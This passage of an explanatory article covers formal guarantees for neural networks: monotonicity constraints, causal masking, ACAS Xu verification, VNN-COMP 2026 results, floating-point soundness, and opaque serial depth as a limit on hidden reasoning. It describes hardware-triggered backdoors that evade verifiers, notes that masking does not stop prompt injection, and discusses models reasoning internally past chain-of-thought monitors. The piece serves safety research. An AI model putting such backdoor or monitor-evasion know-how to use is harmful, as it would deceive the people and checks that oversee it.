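| Before the step | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| After subtracting 0.9 from v₁ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| After subtracting 0.9 from the weight | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The ordinary network now brakes less at the higher speed. The constrained network can learn to brake too gently, but it cannot learn to brake less as speed rises. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) states the general theorem that a network of any depth is monotone if its weights are non-negative and its activation functions, such as ReLU, never decrease.

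The guarantee has a price. A real brake has a maximum force, so suppose the right answers at speeds 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 1. With ReLU and non-negative weights, a network can only compute *convex* functions, which may curve upwards but never level off. Its output at speed 1 is therefore at most the average of its outputs at 0 and 2. If all three errors are at most ε, then

1 − ε ≤ (ε + 1 + ε)/2

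and ε has to be at least 0.25. No amount of training gets below that.

A network with two negative weights gets all three answers right:

force = 1 − ReLU(1 − s)

It is also monotone, because the two minus signs cancel. Checking that all weights are non-negative is therefore a sound test for monotonicity but not a complete one, as *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) also points out. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) bases an architecture on this cancellation and proves that four layers with only non-positive weights and an activation such as ReLU can approximate every monotone function as closely as desired. The proof does not guarantee that training will find the right weights, and both papers warn that constrained networks can be hard to train well.

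### Rate limits, symmetry and causal masking

A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Designers usually want a tiny change in the input not to change the label, and they can partly achieve this by limiting how fast the scores change as the input changes. The *norm* of a layer's weights is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If each layer divides its weights by their norm whenever the norm exceeds 1, no layer stretches distances, whatever the weights are after training. ReLU doesn't stretch distances either, so the output never moves further than the input did. Without the limit, three layers that each stretch distances tenfold could turn a change of 0.1 into a change of 100.

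Under the rate limit, a change of 0.1 in the input moves each score by at most 0.1, so the label cannot change if the highest score leads by more than 0.2. The rate limit holds for all weights, but finding the lead at a given input requires running the network, so the guarantee about the label depends partly on the weights. The limit also rules out some useful functions, because no score can rise from 0 to 1 between two inputs 0.1 apart, even if the right answer does.

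Symmetry works differently. A collision-warning network might receive a list of nearby aircraft, and the order of the list should not matter. The designer can apply one function g to every aircraft, add up the results, and apply another function h to the total:

output = h(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + g(x₃) + ...)

Reordering the list leaves the sum unchanged, whatever g and h have learned. Rotation can be handled similarly. If a network predicts a molecule's effects from only the distances between its atoms, rotating the molecule doesn't change the prediction. But a built-in symmetry helps only if the problem has that symmetry too. Reflecting a molecule also preserves the distances, so no training can teach this network to tell mirror-image molecules apart, even though they can act very differently in the body.

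*Causal masking* prevents a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, from using later text to compute an earlier output. A transformer reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, its attention layers take a weighted average of information across positions, with attention weights proportional to the exponentials of learned scores. The mask replaces the score of every later position with −∞, whose exponential is zero. If three tokens all have a score of 1, the attention weights at position 2 are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Every attention layer applies the mask and the other layers treat each position separately, so the restriction holds for the whole network.

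Causal masking provides a form of noninterference, because later text cannot affect what the model computes at earlier positions. If a model classifies a user's request before a web page enters the conversation, nothing on the page can change that classification. Everything the model writes after reading the page can still depend on it, so masking does not stop prompt injection. The guarantee fails if a designer adds a layer that averages over the whole text, because that layer lets later text affect earlier positions.

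### ACAS Xu: proving properties after training

Most properties engineers want do not follow from any convenient architecture, so engineers have to examine the trained weights. The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the limited memory of certified aircraft hardware. They trained 45 small networks as a prototype replacement, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

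Each network has 300 ReLU units. It receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and computes a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so no finite number of tests can cover them all.

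Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented an algorithm that searches for an input that violates a given property. If it can show that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the region. These were the results:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 for each version | All proved |
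| If it is distant and much slower, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| Six properties of single networks | 1 for each property | 4 proved, 1 violated, 1 timed out |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable, and the mistake was in the formula. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may keep advising it for a while.

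The search is hard because of the ReLU units, each of which either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once we fix which units output zero, the network becomes linear, and a standard algorithm can quickly check the property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method is slow in the worst case.

A two-unit example shows how programs avoid most of the combinations. Let

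y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that y is below 1.5. Each unit outputs at most 1, so a quick estimate gives y ≤ 2, which is not good enough. Now split the problem. If x is positive, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and y = −x. In both cases y ≤ 1, which proves the property. Current programs mostly work like this, using quick estimates where they suffice and splitting where they don't. Reluplex postponed its splits in a similar spirit, and after it had split on about 10% of the units, the remaining ones often settled themselves. Even so, the 41 proofs about the threshold took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits.

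Retraining invalidates such a proof because every estimate in it uses the old weights. If another round of training raises the weight on the first unit from 1 to 1.6, then y is 1.6 at x = 1 and the property is false. The architecture is the same, so the engineers can't see this failure in the diagram and have to run the search again. They don't need to run this check on the monotone brake, however often they retrain it.

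### Verification in 2026

The latest results of this field's yearly competition appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Researchers have made large progress on ACAS Xu. Three programs settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

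The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Second place, with 3,108, went to a verifier that its developers built in two months using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. "Solved" means that the program found either a proof or a counterexample. These are the winner's results on some of the problem sets:

| Problem set | Weights per network | Solved |
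|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Difficulty depends on more than size, since the largest network has a perfect score and some of the smallest have the worst. It also depends heavily on how much of the input may vary, and some of the VGG16 problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The transformers are harder partly because attention multiplies learned quantities together and takes exponentials, which are harder to bound than ReLU.

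The percentages also depend on how the problems were chosen. The transformer set excludes most cases that a simple proof or a simple attack could settle, so 61.5% is not the success rate for a typical image. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these problems. That result may be genuine, but Ladner and colleagues caution that this set may not expose unsound verifiers. Because the set has so few known counterexamples, a program that wrongly declared every problem safe could score very well.

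For images, each proof covers a tiny region around one picture. In the transformer problems, each colour value may differ from the original by at most 1/255, and every picture needs its own proof. A proof can cover much more when the network has only a few inputs. One problem set concerns controllers with a state of two to six numbers, and its properties must hold everywhere in a bounded state space. The winner proved six of the twelve and found counterexamples to the other six, but these networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 weights. Google's open language model Gemma 3 27B has about 200 times as many weights as VGG16, and its input can be a long document.

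Some properties can be either guaranteed by constraints on the network or proved after training. One set of problems, on networks for databases and video streaming, includes monotonicity, and the winner proved all 194 problems in that set. An engineer who finds sign constraints too restrictive may therefore be able to train without them and prove monotonicity afterwards, though the proof holds only for the stated range of inputs and until the network is retrained.

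Developers often train networks to make numeric proofs easier, and this training can lower accuracy too. One network for the ten-class image set CIFAR-10, trained for changes of up to 2/255, classifies 84% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that the label stays correct under such changes for 66%. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 classifies 57% correctly, and a verifier could prove this robustness for 35%.

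### When the computer rounds

All the arguments so far treat weights and inputs as exact numbers. Computers store them with limited precision and round after every operation, so the order of operations can matter. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give this example in double precision, the more precise of the two common formats:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

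In the top line, the 1 is lost to rounding because it is too small relative to 2⁵³. Graphics processors split long sums among many threads, so the order of addition can vary between machines or between runs.

Floating-point rounding is enough to break the symmetry guarantee. If a network adds up one term for each aircraft, the order doesn't matter in exact arithmetic. But if the terms are 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³, the computed total depends on the order of addition. Real networks rarely use such extreme numbers, and the discrepancy is usually in the last digits, but it can still change a decision when two scores are almost equal.

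Rounding does less damage to monotonicity, because it can make two different numbers equal but never reverses their order. The rounded brake network is still monotone if the computer always performs the operations in the same order. If the order changes from run to run, a slightly higher speed can produce a slightly lower force. Causal masking has a similar weakness. Software may divide a longer text among its parallel workers differently, so later tokens could change the last digits of an earlier output even though their attention weights are exactly zero.

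Rounding errors in either the network or the verifier can invalidate proofs about trained weights. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed and so did not guarantee soundness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this matters by using a systematic search to find inputs that refuted a verifier's claims.

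Even a verifier that allows for its own rounding can prove a property of the theoretical network, which uses exact arithmetic, that the deployed network lacks. Szász and colleagues distinguish these two networks, and they built networks with backdoors triggered by the computer the network runs on, whatever the input. For instance, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. An attacker can use a unit that computes this sum as a hidden switch, so that the network behaves well in exact arithmetic but misclassifies nearly everything on the target machine. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as one way to prove properties of the deployed network.

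The competition has tightened its rules for a related reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that satisfied a problem's conditions only approximately, so one program could prove a property while another claimed to refute it, and the judges could count both as right. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another program's proof only if it satisfies the conditions exactly when run in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues concede that cases very close to the boundary may still depend on numerical details of that environment.

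### Properties without a formula

A verifier can only check a property that is written as a formula. The rule "if the other aircraft is directly ahead, do not advise 'clear of conflict'" is easy to write as inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs. Some properties that compare two runs can also be written as formulas, such as "changing the applicant's gender does not change the score". These formulas apply the same network twice, which the competition's old specification language did not allow but its 2026 version does.

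Language is harder, as one of the competition's problem sets shows. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when somebody asks. To formalize part of this rule, the researchers generated paraphrases of questions such as "Are you a robot?" and used a language model to convert every sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers then drew the smallest box around the numbers for each question and its paraphrases, and asked whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the correct label. They built other boxes from requests for medical advice. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 boxes, proving 418 and finding a counterexample in each of the other 662.

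Even a perfect result would fall well short of what the law requires. A paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box. A box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be one that no user could type. The proof covers only the classifier that recognises the question, not the chatbot that answers it.

Honesty has no agreed formula. A false answer may be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the model in some sense believes, and the text alone does not settle which. Harmlessness depends on what people do with an answer, since the same paragraph about a poison may help a doctor or a murderer. Researchers can train a second model to score answers for honesty and harmlessness and prove properties of that model, but the guarantee then covers only the scores.

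### How much a model can compute without writing it down

Even if nobody can specify honest reasoning, being able to read a model's reasoning would help. Language models often work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers monitor this *chain of thought* for signs of trouble. This monitoring is less useful if the model can do all its important thinking internally. In 2026, two groups published ways to bound how much internal thinking a model's architecture allows.

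*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest chain of simple operations that a model can complete between one readable step and the next, where each operation has to wait for the one before. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one. Adding four numbers therefore counts as two operations, because two pairs can be added at once and then their sums.

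Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output:

| Layer | Steps in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer 1 | multiply, ReLU | 2 |
| Hidden layer 2 | multiply, add four numbers, ReLU | 4 |
| Output | multiply, add four numbers | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

This network cannot carry out more than nine of these steps in sequence, whatever weights training produces. The calculation of this limit does not use the weights.

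In an ordinary transformer, information can return from the last layer to the first only through a token that the model has written. If the tokens count as readable, the opaque depth is the depth of a single pass through the layers, however long the model reasons. For the Google Gemma 3 models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed, the bound at maximum text length ranges from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. These figures are upper limits, which is enough for a safety guarantee, and a better arrangement of the same calculation might be shallower.

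Other designs raise or remove the limit. Some researchers have proposed models that reason in *latent* steps, feeding their internal numbers back into the first layer instead of writing a token. A thousand such steps would increase the depth of the smallest Gemma model from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. If a model can also store unreadable notes and use them in later conversations, its architecture alone sets no bound on the depth.

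The weak point is the word "readable". Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that anyone who knows the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment can apply before training starts. Tokens count as readable if all of these hold:

- The model originally learned to use them by imitating text or other media that people understand.
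- Nobody has since added new kinds of output, such as raw internal numbers.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a code for something else.

For a standard transformer with L layers, internal width d and a text of S tokens, they estimate the depth as roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Making the text eight times longer adds less than 4%, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Sheffield and colleagues find that no open model that reasons in writing exceeds 17,000, and that depth has grown slowly in recent years.

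A low depth rules out long hidden chains of reasoning, but not short ones. Thousands of steps may be enough to plan a simple deception, and a shallow model can still do a great deal in parallel. Training can also teach a model to fit several written steps into one pass without changing its depth. The measure also counts chain-of-thought tokens as readable even if ordinary training turns them into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because the measure is available before training, and they recommend measuring separately how well people can monitor the finished model.

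OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why both measurements matter. Its chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models, yet the company's chief scientist says its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear, but think greater depth may have contributed, perhaps two or three times that of the models just before Astra. They want developers to publish each model's depth, which outsiders cannot calculate while the architecture is secret.
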